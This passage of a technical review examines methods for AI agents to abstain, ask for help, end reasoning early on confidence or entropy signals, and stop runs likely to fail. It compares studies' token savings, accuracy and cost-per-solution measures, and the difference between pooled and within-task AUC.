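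The same reward would be a poor way to teach a model to give up on questions that are too hard for it. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores 0 and declining scores −1, so a model with no idea how to solve the problem should guess. An agent may also discover a missing password or an unavailable seat many steps into a task, so it would have to repeat the judgment as it learned more, rather than judging only at the start. The study did not test this.

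### Rewarding a request for help

An agent is more likely to collapse into always handing tasks to a stronger model than into always giving up, because a handover earns more reward. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the stronger model solves 90% of the tasks it receives. With a penalty of 0.3 per handover, handing over a task earns 0.6 on average, so the agent should keep a task only if its own chance of success is above 60%. An agent that starts training with a 40% chance on every task earns the most by handing them all over, and then it has no chance to improve. A developer could withhold the option until the agent is more capable, much as Gao and colleagues delayed the full reward for declining.

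There is much less evidence on training agents to ask for help than on training them to abstain. The most direct test is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which trained agents on database queries and software engineering with a tool for asking a person questions. The benchmark measures precision, the share of the agent's questions that were worth asking, and recall, the share of necessary questions that it asked. An agent that needed to ask eight questions, and asked six of them plus four unnecessary ones, would have a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. The benchmark combines the two into a score called Ask-F1, which would be 67% in this example.

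That score is available only at the end of a run, so the researchers split it into two rewards for training. The first is calculated for each question when the agent asks it, to discourage needless requests. The second is given at the end and depends on how much of the missing information the agent obtained. An agent that never asks would miss the second reward, while asking about everything would lower the first.

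After training on 120 tasks in each domain, agents asked more of the necessary questions on new tasks (higher recall), and a smaller share of their questions was needless (higher precision). They also became more likely to solve a task within three attempts. Training in one domain improved judgment in the other, which the researchers take as evidence of a general skill. However, each domain had only 30 test tasks, so the result of a single task shifts the success rate by more than three percentage points.

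Ask-F1 also doesn't account for the person's time, so a question that takes a minute to answer counts the same as one that takes an hour. Shaikh writes the objective as a total penalty, with a small penalty for each step, a fixed one for a handover and a larger one for a wrong final answer. A developer could use the negative of that total as a training reward and set the handover penalty to reflect the helper's actual time. Shaikh applied the formula only in a simulation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a real model with explicit penalties for errors and handovers, but only on single decisions.

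## Can a model's confidence show when it has reasoned enough?

A model that already has its answer may have good reason to stop, but reasoning models often write thousands more tokens checking the answer and trying other methods. Early exit ends the reasoning once some signal, usually a measure of confidence, suggests that more reasoning won't help. On questions that mostly test recall, this has cut token use by about two thirds with a small loss of accuracy. On harder problems the savings are usually smaller, and studies differ on how much accuracy is lost. Early exit does little on problems the model can't solve, because the model may never become confident enough to trigger it.

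### Asking for an answer partway through

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced a method called DEER that needs no training. DEER treats each "Wait" in the reasoning, which usually marks a new line of thought, as a chance to stop. The software replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer. The software then takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in that answer and computes

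confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. If the confidence is above 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes up its answer. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model carries on from where it was.

Suppose the first trial answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80. Their product is 0.71 and its cube root is 0.89, so the model continues reasoning. At the next "Wait", the probabilities are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The cube root of their product is 0.98, so the model stops reasoning.

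Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens, but it can also hide a doubtful token. If 19 tokens of a 20-token answer each have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.5, the confidence is still 0.96.

Yang and colleagues tested DEER on three main models, using four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. The models used 19% to 43% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose by 0.9 to 5.0 percentage points. On three sets of programming tasks, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 80% fewer tokens with almost the same accuracy. Results varied little for thresholds between 0.90 and 0.97. Lower thresholds saved few extra tokens and reduced accuracy much more.

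### Does stopping early raise accuracy?

Early exit can raise accuracy if a model would otherwise talk itself out of a right answer. But when Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested DEER on some of the same models and problems, accuracy fell. These are the two studies' results on AIME 2024:

| Model | Tested by | Full reasoning | DEER |
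|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Yang and colleagues | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Xu and colleagues | 55.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yang and colleagues | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Xu and colleagues | 81.5% | 70.4% |

The models' scores differ more between studies with full reasoning than with DEER. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their 55.6% for the DeepSeek model is close to the 55.4% that Liu, Dong and colleagues measured in their work on length penalties.

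A tighter length limit may explain the lower scores for full reasoning. A model that hits the limit before answering gets no credit, and early exit lets it answer correctly in some of those runs. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model found the right answer in its first step, then kept rechecking it and never gave a final answer. They also found that DEER improved accuracy more when the limit was tight. Early exit may therefore help a developer who has to set a low limit, but the accuracy gain is weak evidence that models reason better when they stop sooner.

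### Other signals, and the access they need

DEER requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Dynasor-CoT, one of the methods Yang and colleagues compared it with, works without them. It interrupts the model at regular intervals, prompts it for its current answer, and ends the reasoning when three answers in a row agree, so it can't exit before the third check.

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid trial answers altogether. After each paragraph of reasoning, the software inserts the marker that normally ends it and looks at the probabilities for the single token that would come next. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. The rule waits for the entropy to settle, using a running average M and a running variance V:

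V ← (1 − α)V + α(entropy − M)².

With α at 0.2, V reflects roughly the last five readings, and the model stops reasoning once V falls below a set threshold. Each check takes about as much compute as generating one token. The method saved 12% to 22% of the tokens on MATH and AIME 2025 without lowering accuracy. It may work less well when the answer is a long program, because the first token reveals little about the rest.

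A second model can also supply the entropy. Wang and colleagues ran a 4-billion-parameter model on their own hardware to decide when Claude 3.7 Sonnet should stop. Stopping early saved at least a minute on each of three AIME questions. This method works only if the service shows the reasoning as the model writes it, and Wang and colleagues knew of no other closed model whose reasoning was shown in full.

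A probe needs the most access to the model because it reads the model's activations. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split a model's reasoning into sections that each reached an answer, and had another model label those answers right or wrong. They trained a probe to predict the label at the end of each section. Stopping when the probe gave an answer a high probability of being right cut token use by up to 24% without losing accuracy.

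All these methods can react to a brief lull in the model's uncertainty. Xu and colleagues therefore use change-point detection, a statistical method for deciding when a series of readings has shifted. At each step, the model gives a trial answer and the software measures its average entropy. From 100 sample runs, the researchers estimated which entropy values are typical before and after a model settles on an answer. Each new reading then changes a running score:

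S = max(0, previous S + log(f₁/f₀)),

where f₁ is how likely the reading would be after the model has settled and f₀ how likely it would be before. The model exits when S reaches a threshold, h. Suppose h is 5 and successive readings contribute +2, −3, +2, +2 and +2. The score goes 2, 0, 2, 4, 6, so the model exits at the fifth reading, and the misleading first one does no harm.

If the model never settles, the method guarantees an average of at least e^h steps before a false alarm stops it, or about 148 steps when h is 5. This guarantee is only approximate in practice, because the typical values are estimates and successive readings depend on each other. It also doesn't ensure that the answer is right. If the model settles on a wrong answer, stopping there is not a false alarm, because the rule has detected a real change.

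The table compares the five signals. Xu and colleagues' figures are averages over three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Signal | Access needed | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a trial answer (DEER) | Token probabilities | 19–43% | +0.9 to +5.0 points | Yang and colleagues |
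| Confidence in a trial answer (DEER) | Token probabilities | 9% | −4.6 points | Xu and colleagues |
| Three matching answers (Dynasor-CoT) | Ability to interrupt and ask | 7–16% | −0.5 to +4.0 points | Yang and colleagues |
| Three matching answers (Dynasor-CoT) | Ability to interrupt and ask | 9% | −5.6 points | Xu and colleagues |
| Entropy after the end marker | Token probabilities, or visible reasoning and a second model | 12–22% | No loss reported | Wang and colleagues |
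| Probe | Internal activations and labeled answers | Up to 24% | No loss reported | Zhang and colleagues |
| Change-point detection | Token probabilities and sample runs | 10% | −1.3 points | Xu and colleagues |

Yang and colleagues included easier problems, so their savings should be larger. In Xu and colleagues' direct comparison, change-point detection lost the least accuracy and saved slightly more tokens than the other two. (They report a saving of 11.1%, but their average token counts give 10.1%.)

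Token savings also overstate the time saved, because the checks take time. On AIME 2025, Dynasor-CoT cut tokens by 12% but time by only 2%, while change-point detection cut tokens by 19% and time by 17%.

### Why easy questions allow large savings

On some questions, the reasoning apparently contributes very little to the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would choose, using the model's activations up to any point in its reasoning. They tested the probe on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When they stopped the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. At that rate, a model that gets 90% of questions right with full reasoning would get about 87% right.

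Most MMLU questions test recall, so a large model can often produce the answer as soon as it has read the question. In 215 of 522 runs, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed.

GPQA-Diamond questions usually take several steps of working. At the start of the reasoning, the probe did about as well as guessing, and its accuracy rose gradually as the model wrote more. Another model that saw only the written reasoning got better at predicting the answer at almost the same rate, which suggests the original model was working out the answer as it wrote. Even so, stopping at 80% confidence kept 97% of the performance and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives different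 savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, but doesn't give the thresholds used.

Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A threshold that saves most of a large model's tokens may therefore save a much smaller share of a small model's tokens.

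### Deciding before any reasoning

If a model has its answer to a question from the start, the software could skip the reasoning. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether early-exit signals can identify such questions in advance. They gave the model empty or ready-made reasoning, applied each signal once, and then either let the model reason normally or made it answer directly.

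This was harder than exiting midway. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, DEER's confidence measure saved only 4.6% of the tokens on MATH and 2.1% on GPQA-Diamond, with almost no change in accuracy. Yang and colleagues had saved 44% and 47% with the same model and measure by checking confidence throughout the reasoning, although the studies' setups differed. Asking the model to state its confidence in words saved 57% of the tokens on MATH, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.6% on MATH and from 47.5% to 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond.

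A single early check uses less information, since the model hasn't yet worked on the question. A wrong decision at that point also lasts for the whole answer. With repeated checks, if one wrongly lets the model continue, the next can stop it a few hundred tokens later. Davidov and colleagues found the same advantage for repeated checks when the decision was whether to give up.

### How much should an agent think before it acts?

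An agent reasons before each action, so it may overthink dozens of times in one run. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) presents StreamStop, a system that learns how much reasoning each action needs. Oh and Lee recorded agents' reasoning, cut it off every 16 tokens, and had the agent choose an action from the reasoning up to each cut. They labeled a cut as sufficient if that action matched the one the agent chose after reasoning in full.

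StreamStop needs only the reasoning text. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter model reads it, and a small network called a stop head decides whether to wait or stop. Oh and Lee trained only the stop head. Stopping at checkpoint t earns

γ^t

if the action matches and nothing if it doesn't. The discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1, so a match is worth less the longer the agent waits. Since the recordings show what would have happened at every checkpoint, training can calculate the average reward of a stopping policy exactly, without trial and error.

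Suppose the chance of a match is 60% at the tenth checkpoint. With γ at 0.99, waiting another 30 checkpoints (480 tokens) is worthwhile only if that chance rises to at least 81%. With γ at 0.995, 70% is enough, and with γ at 0.98, even a 100% chance would not justify the wait. The stop head takes γ as an input, so a developer can change the trade-off without retraining it.

Oh and Lee tested StreamStop in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with reasoning tokens per run in brackets. Of the several fixed limits they chose using separate tasks, it includes only the most successful.

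| Environment and model | Full reasoning | StreamStop, γ = 0.99 | Fixed limit | Matching answers | Entropy from a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% (5,945) | 42.8% (3,464) | 39.0% (3,348) | 31.7% (2,082) | 33.2% (2,369) |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano | 34.5% (5,374) | 36.3% (3,263) | 32.5% (1,599) | 36.2% (2,338) | 29.5% (2,035) |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1% (45,380) | 49.2% (21,665) | 50.1% (12,562) | 48.1% (17,868) | 48.8% (15,095) |
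| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1% (10,980) | 46.1% (8,977) | 45.4% (6,500) | 44.6% (7,718) | 49.2% (8,596) |

The first row is the best case for StreamStop. It used 42% fewer tokens than full reasoning with about the same success, and it solved more tasks than a fixed limit that used nearly as many tokens. In the third row, a fixed limit did about as well as StreamStop with 42% fewer tokens. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between repeated tests. (The Gemini figures refer to a written plan, because the service hides the model's own reasoning.)

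One WebShop decision shows why it matters when reasoning stops. The customer wanted red and black pumps in size 8, and the agent was looking at a pair of shoes. Its early reasoning pointed to selecting the size, and the matching-answers and entropy rules both ended the reasoning there. StreamStop let the reasoning continue until the agent noticed that the shoes probably weren't red and black, so the agent went back to the search page. StreamStop still cut off almost half of the reasoning.

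StreamStop's target is the agent's action after full reasoning, which may be wrong. Oh and Lee reduced this risk by training only on successful runs. StreamStop also does not determine whether the whole run should end. An agent without a database password could still make 50 useless login attempts, with only brief reasoning before each.

### Confidently wrong

Early exit can lock in a mistake that more reasoning would have corrected. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that followed Python 2 rules. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer, but exiting at 90% confidence would have kept the wrong one.

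The risk of stopping on a wrong answer depends on what the signal measures. Zhang and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether an answer is right. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts what the model will eventually say. Matching answers show only that the model is repeating itself. The last two signals can be accurate about the model and still lead it to stop on a wrong answer. When DEER stopped Qwen3 models of various sizes, 88% to 98% of their answers were right, depending on the benchmark. Some of the wrong answers would presumably have been wrong after full reasoning too.

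### Does a threshold transfer to new tasks?

A 95% confidence threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are accurate on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this with probes for an 8-billion-parameter model. On MATH, a probe trained on other MATH problems gave confidence scores that were off by an average of 3 percentage points. On AIME, the same probe was off by 28 points, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME.

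The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, was 0.76 on AIME, compared with 0.80 for the AIME probe. Its ranking of answers carried over much better than the scores themselves, so a developer could probably keep the probe but would have to choose a new threshold.

Boppana and colleagues' probe transferred better. They trained it only on MMLU questions, and its confidence remained accurate on GPQA-Diamond. Both benchmarks offer four options, though, so they are more alike than school mathematics and an agent's next action. Even though the probe's confidence was accurate, they reported different thresholds for the two benchmarks, 95% and 80%, at the same relative loss of performance. A developer needs questions with known answers from the new task to find such a threshold.

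### Problems that never cross the threshold

A confidence threshold saves tokens only on problems where the model becomes confident. Suppose a model gets 100 problems with a cap of 10,000 tokens each. Without early exit, it settles on an answer to 60 of them after 8,000 tokens each and reaches the cap on the other 40 without settling on one. If early exit halves the reasoning on the 60, the total falls from 880,000 tokens to 640,000. The other 40 still use 400,000 tokens, so their share rises from 45% to 63%.

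The same thing happens in experiments. Yang and colleagues found that DEER stopped the model less often on harder benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that their entropy signal often failed to settle on GPQA-Diamond questions the model couldn't solve, so the model used its whole budget. For that benchmark, they reported savings only on questions the model got right in more than 80% of attempts. The savings on a normal mix of questions would be smaller.

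They suggest adding a second rule that stops the model when its progress stalls. Davidov and colleagues' probe is similar in that it ends an attempt once the chance of success falls too low. Such a rule needs evidence that the attempt will fail, because low confidence is also normal early in successful attempts. For an agent, that means predicting the outcome of the whole run while much of the work remains.

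## Does it pay to stop runs that look likely to fail?

Stopping runs that look likely to fail can lower the average cost of a solved task, mainly when the monitor is very cheap and the runs are expensive. But monitors also end runs that would have succeeded, and the usual measure of savings gives those losses far less weight than most users would. In one test, a monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24% but lost 40 of 144 solutions. There is also good evidence that early monitors mostly detect hard tasks and can't identify which attempt at a task is going wrong. If so, restarting from scratch gains little, although restarting with the first run's edits has raised the success rate.

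### How a monitor learns from finished runs

Developers can train a monitor on old runs with known outcomes. Unlike the self-reported "impossible" that Lin and colleagues tested, the monitor doesn't depend on the agent's own judgment. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected runs by GPT models on 4,867 programming tasks and cut them into short windows, each containing the step count and the latest three actions with their results. They labeled windows from failed runs ABORT. Windows from successful runs got CONTINUE, or DELIVER if they came from the last two steps.

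The researchers fine-tuned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the label. The software reads the probability each copy assigns to ABORT compared with the other two labels, then averages the five results. The copies don't generate any text. The software checks the run at step 5 and every three steps after that.

These labels are rough. If a run is going well at step 5 but goes wrong at step 30 and fails, its step-5 window is still labeled ABORT. Some early windows from failed runs will therefore look just like windows from successful ones, which limits how accurate early predictions can be.

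The threshold for stopping comes only from successful runs. One score above the threshold ends a run, so only each successful run's highest score matters. Liang and colleagues had 90 successful GPT runs and wanted to stop at most 5% of them, which allows four. They therefore put the threshold just above the fifth-highest of the 90 scores. If the top five were 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88, the threshold would be just above 0.88. Because this method doesn't use failed runs, the 5% target doesn't indicate how many failures the monitor will catch.

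The target also holds only if new successes resemble the old ones. With the same agent and threshold, StopLoss stopped 1.0% of the runs that would have succeeded on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs have more checks, and so more chances to cross the threshold. But the median successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, a difference of only one check, so successful runs on Pro probably also looked more like failures. In one false abort on Verified, the monitor gave a score of 0.955 when the agent was repeatedly trying to recover a stuck terminal, but the complete run fixed the bug.

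### What a monitor has to save

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, so a solution costs $1.67 on average. A monitor stops 20 of the failures and 3 of the successes halfway through, which saves $11.50. If the monitor costs $1, the total is $89.50 for 57 solutions, or $1.57 each. If it costs $8, the total is $96.50, or $1.69 each, which is more than without the monitor.

Liang and colleagues call this measure cost per retained solve. It is the total cost, including monitoring, divided by the number of successes that survive. A monitor lowers it only if

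g > m + r,

where g is the share of the original running cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the same amount, and r is the share of successes lost. In the example, g is 11.5% and r is 5%, so monitoring must cost less than 6.5% of the original bill, or $6.50.

Cost per solution accounts for a lost solution only by removing it from the count. In effect, losing 5% of solutions counts the same as spending 5% more, so the measure values each lost solution at $1.67, whatever it was worth to the user. If a solution is worth $10, the 100 runs return a net $500 without the monitor and $480.50 with the $1 monitor, even though the monitor lowers the cost per solution.

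The low charge makes sense for someone with an endless supply of similar tasks, because the $10.50 saved would pay for six or seven new solutions, more than the three lost. It is misleading for someone who needs these particular tasks done.

### What StopLoss saved

Liang and colleagues replayed finished runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and calculated what would have happened if a monitor had stopped them. They compared StopLoss with general-purpose models acting as judges, which read the same windows and estimated the chance of failure. The table shows StopLoss and the most accurate judge in each setting. The run counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

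| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | AUC | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Monitoring cost | Change in cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.62 | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 25 of 306 | 24 of 119 | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.56 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | $0.44 | +0.2% |
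| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 14 of 326 | 32 of 99 | $127.13 | +34.7% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | 0.61 | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 | $0.20 | −24.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 19 of 144 | 20 of 69 | $15.36 | +59.3% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | 0.58 | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 | $0.30 | −30.6% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 5 of 107 | 33 of 106 | $34.59 | −26.5% |

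On Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss kept 99% of the successes but stopped only nine runs. It saved about $1.55 of the $28.44 that the 425 complete runs cost, and it lost three solutions. That is roughly 50 cents saved per lost bug fix, and most users would rather have the fix.

On Pro with the same agent, StopLoss stopped more successes than failures, yet the cost per retained solve fell by almost a quarter. The stopped runs were expensive, so total cost fell by about 45% while the number of solutions fell by 28%. Stopping a run that would have succeeded lowers the cost per solve if that run would have cost much more than the average solution. A plain step cap would also stop expensive runs, but the savings comparison doesn't include one. The published figures imply that losing the 40 solutions saved roughly $11, or less than 30 cents per solution.

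The case for stopping is stronger with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 12 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna. On Pro, StopLoss cut Sonnet's total cost by about 36% but lost nine solutions, so it probably saved more than $10 per lost solution. On Verified, StopLoss never stopped a Sonnet run, so it only added its own small cost.

### Why accurate judges lost money

On Verified, Claude Opus 5 was by far the best at telling failing Sonnet runs from successful ones, but using it to stop runs raised the cost per retained solve by a third. Stopping runs early saved 16.0% of the running cost, but the checks added 44.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs cost more than the runs did.

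The judges read only a short window, but every three steps they reasoned at high effort before giving a percentage. An Opus 5 check on Verified cost about 7.7 cents, compared with about 0.02 cents for StopLoss. With the same accuracy, Opus 5 would have broken even if its checks had cost about a quarter as much. A developer might cut the cost that far by checking less often or asking for less reasoning, at some risk to accuracy.

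An expensive judge can also be worth its cost when runs are expensive. On Pro with Sonnet, all three Claude judges lowered the cost per retained solve. Opus 5 lowered it slightly less than StopLoss did, but it lost fewer solutions and stopped more failures. It would be the better choice for anyone who values a solution at $10 or more.

### Signals that cost almost nothing

Some monitors don't use a second language model. Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, built one for agents that run on a laptop, where a long task drains the battery and heats the machine. At one early step, a set of decision trees predicts whether the run will fail, using numbers the model produces anyway: the ten lowest token probabilities in each step, the length of each step and how much each step repeats the one before. Each prediction uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours.

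The AgentStop monitor cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% on difficult research questions and coding tasks, and lost less than 5% of successes. Wasted energy means the energy spent on failed runs, on successes that the monitor wrongly stopped, and on running the monitor itself. If failed runs use half of all energy, a 20% cut in waste lowers the total by only about 10%.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called FailFast to monitor runs. It has 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to add less than 1% to the computing. FailFast reads the task description and the last eight steps, and never stops a run in its first 20 steps. In addition to training it on final outcomes, the researchers replayed each run's commands and tested the unfinished code along the way, so the monitor also learned to estimate how many of the originally failing tests now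 passed. They also paired successful runs with failed runs on the same task at a similar stage, and trained the monitor to score the successful ones higher.

The table shows the share of tokens saved on SWE-bench Verified when each method was set to stop at most 5% of successful runs. The method in the last column stops runs by step count alone. FailFast was trained only on Qwen3.6-27B's runs.

| Agent | FailFast | AgentStop, checking at every step | Run length alone |
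|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | – | 12.0% |

FailFast saved more than a well-chosen step limit for every agent. AgentStop saved barely more than such a limit, and it can't monitor Gemini, which doesn't provide token probabilities. Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same runs they tested, which normally makes a method look better than it is, but a check that used separate tasks for choosing thresholds and for testing gave nearly the same results.

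With the 5% target, the monitor stopped 67 of 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. With a 25% target, it stopped 194 runs and saved 49% of the tokens, but it ended 80 of the 333 runs that would have succeeded. Tokens per solution fell by about 16% with the 5% target and 33% with the 25% target, so ranking monitors by that measure would again favor the one that loses more solutions.

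### Reading the agent's internal state

A probe may detect likely failure before it shows in the agent's actions. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple probes on the activations of three small models in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, and WebShop, the simulated online shop. After each of the first six rounds, a gate ends the run if the probe's failure score is too high.

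Six gates can stop more successful runs than one. If two gates each let 98% of successful runs through, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on whether the gates stop the same runs. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of strictness settings for the six gates on a separate set of tasks and kept the one that saved the most while meeting an overall target.

When the target was to keep 90% of successes, stopping runs early saved at most 60.2% of generated tokens on TextCraft and 54.9% on WebShop. With a 95% target, these figures fell to 45.0% and 41.5%. The weakest combination of model and environment saved 24.7% with the 90% target and 13.6% with the 95% target. Using the model's activations helped most for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, where a probe on them saved 41.6% with the 95% target, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used only observable signs, such as error messages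 and token probabilities.

Ruan and colleagues also calculate how many successful runs a developer needs to guarantee a limit on lost successes. If a monitor kept only 95% of successes, the chance that it would keep all n in a fresh sample is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 59. A developer who wants to be 95% confident of keeping at least 95% of successes therefore needs at least 59 new successes with no false aborts. For 99%, the developer needs 299. By the same reasoning, StopLoss's data, 90 successes with four false aborts allowed, could support only a guarantee of losing no more than about 10% of successes, and only on similar tasks.

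### Hard task or bad run?

A monitor can score well by recognizing hard tasks without learning anything about how a run is going. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent tried each task ten times and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Imagine a predictor that never looks at a run and simply gives each run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Comparing every failure with every success gives 100 pairs:

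| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | 0 |

Ties count as half. The predictor's AUC over all pairs, called pooled AUC, is 0.90, which looks excellent. Its within-task AUC, which compares only runs of the same task, is exactly 0.50, the same as guessing. In general,

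pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × AUC across tasks,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is 0.18 in this example but only about 0.0007 in one collection of 5,000 runs on 500 tasks. A monitor that went from guessing to perfection on pairs from the same task would raise the pooled AUC in that collection by about 0.0003.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested the difference on 147,002 runs by four combinations of coding model and scaffold. They predicted each run's outcome once it had reached 20,000 tokens. In the largest set, 88% of the agents had run a test by then and 33% had edited code. A model based on counts of the agent's actions had a within-task AUC of 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings. A language model adapted from FailFast also scored 0.50, although it had trained on pairs from the same task.

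The signal improved slowly. In the largest set, within-task AUC reached 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, by which point 77% of the runs had ended. Even at the end of a run, measuring how much the agent's edits overlapped with the known repair gave an AUC of only 0.62.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report similar results for other monitors, including probes on coding agents' activations. For weak agents running Llama 3 models, within-task AUC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, so the signal may be easier to find when an agent makes cruder mistakes. The two studies share an author and one set of 67,074 runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

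The same pattern appears in separate data on mathematical reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published probe that predicts from an answer's first four tokens whether it will be right. The probe's AUC was 0.849 when answers to all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, when it compared answers to the same problem. Bulut leaves open whether signals are stronger just after a model writes an intermediate answer, where several methods for ending reasoning measure confidence.

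### What the objection leaves standing

Stopping a run on a hopeless task saves money even if the monitor has recognized only the task, and not anything about the particular run. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that a developer could then skip the task at the start, instead of paying for 20,000 tokens first. This is right when the task description reveals the difficulty, but sometimes the difficulty appears only during the work. The coding agent without a database password may not discover that it needs one until step 10. All attempts at that task fail, so it contributes no pairs to within-task AUC, and a monitor that correctly stopped every attempt would get no credit.

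On ordinary coding tasks, a run's early steps seem to add little predictive information beyond the task description. In the largest set of runs, they raised pooled AUC from 0.57 to 0.61. Task difficulty still explains much of the variation in outcomes, and developers can use it without stopping any runs. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed runs under a fixed token budget, they solved more tasks by choosing tasks according to their expected chance of success per token than by stopping doubtful runs. Stopping runs early helped only once within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 of early monitors.

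StopLoss saved money with much lower accuracy, but it was tested differently. The fixed-budget replay could return to an unsolved task, so stopping a run helped only if that run was worse than another attempt. In the StopLoss test, each agent had one run per task, so giving up on a hard task counted as a saving and within-task AUC can't be calculated. The reported savings are arithmetically correct, but they don't show that StopLoss can detect a bad attempt at a solvable task. Its input doesn't include the task description, so any information it has about difficulty comes from the run.

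FailFast's results are more vulnerable to the objection. With a 15% target on Qwen3.6-27B, it caught 58.1% of failing runs. A version without the recent steps still caught 44.9%, slightly more than AgentStop. The recent steps clearly help, though some of the information in them may be about how hard the task is. On the other hand, Srinivasan and colleagues left the training on unfinished code out of their test and made one prediction at a fixed point, while FailFast can wait for later evidence. FailFast's within-task AUC might be above chance, but Wang and colleagues report only results pooled over tasks.

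It is unclear whether the probes in TextCraft and WebShop detect a failing attempt or a difficult task. Ruan and colleagues kept the training and test tasks separate, which prevents the probes from memorizing tasks, but they could still recognize a difficult kind of task. On WebShop, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, so the run itself added a great deal of information. That information might be about the attempt (the agent opened the wrong product) or the task (the shop has nothing suitable).

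### Starting again

A restart makes sense only if the new attempt is more likely to succeed than the old one. A monitor that detects only task difficulty can't show this, because the new attempt faces the same task. A cold restart, which keeps nothing from the first run, also discards whatever the agent has learned about the program.

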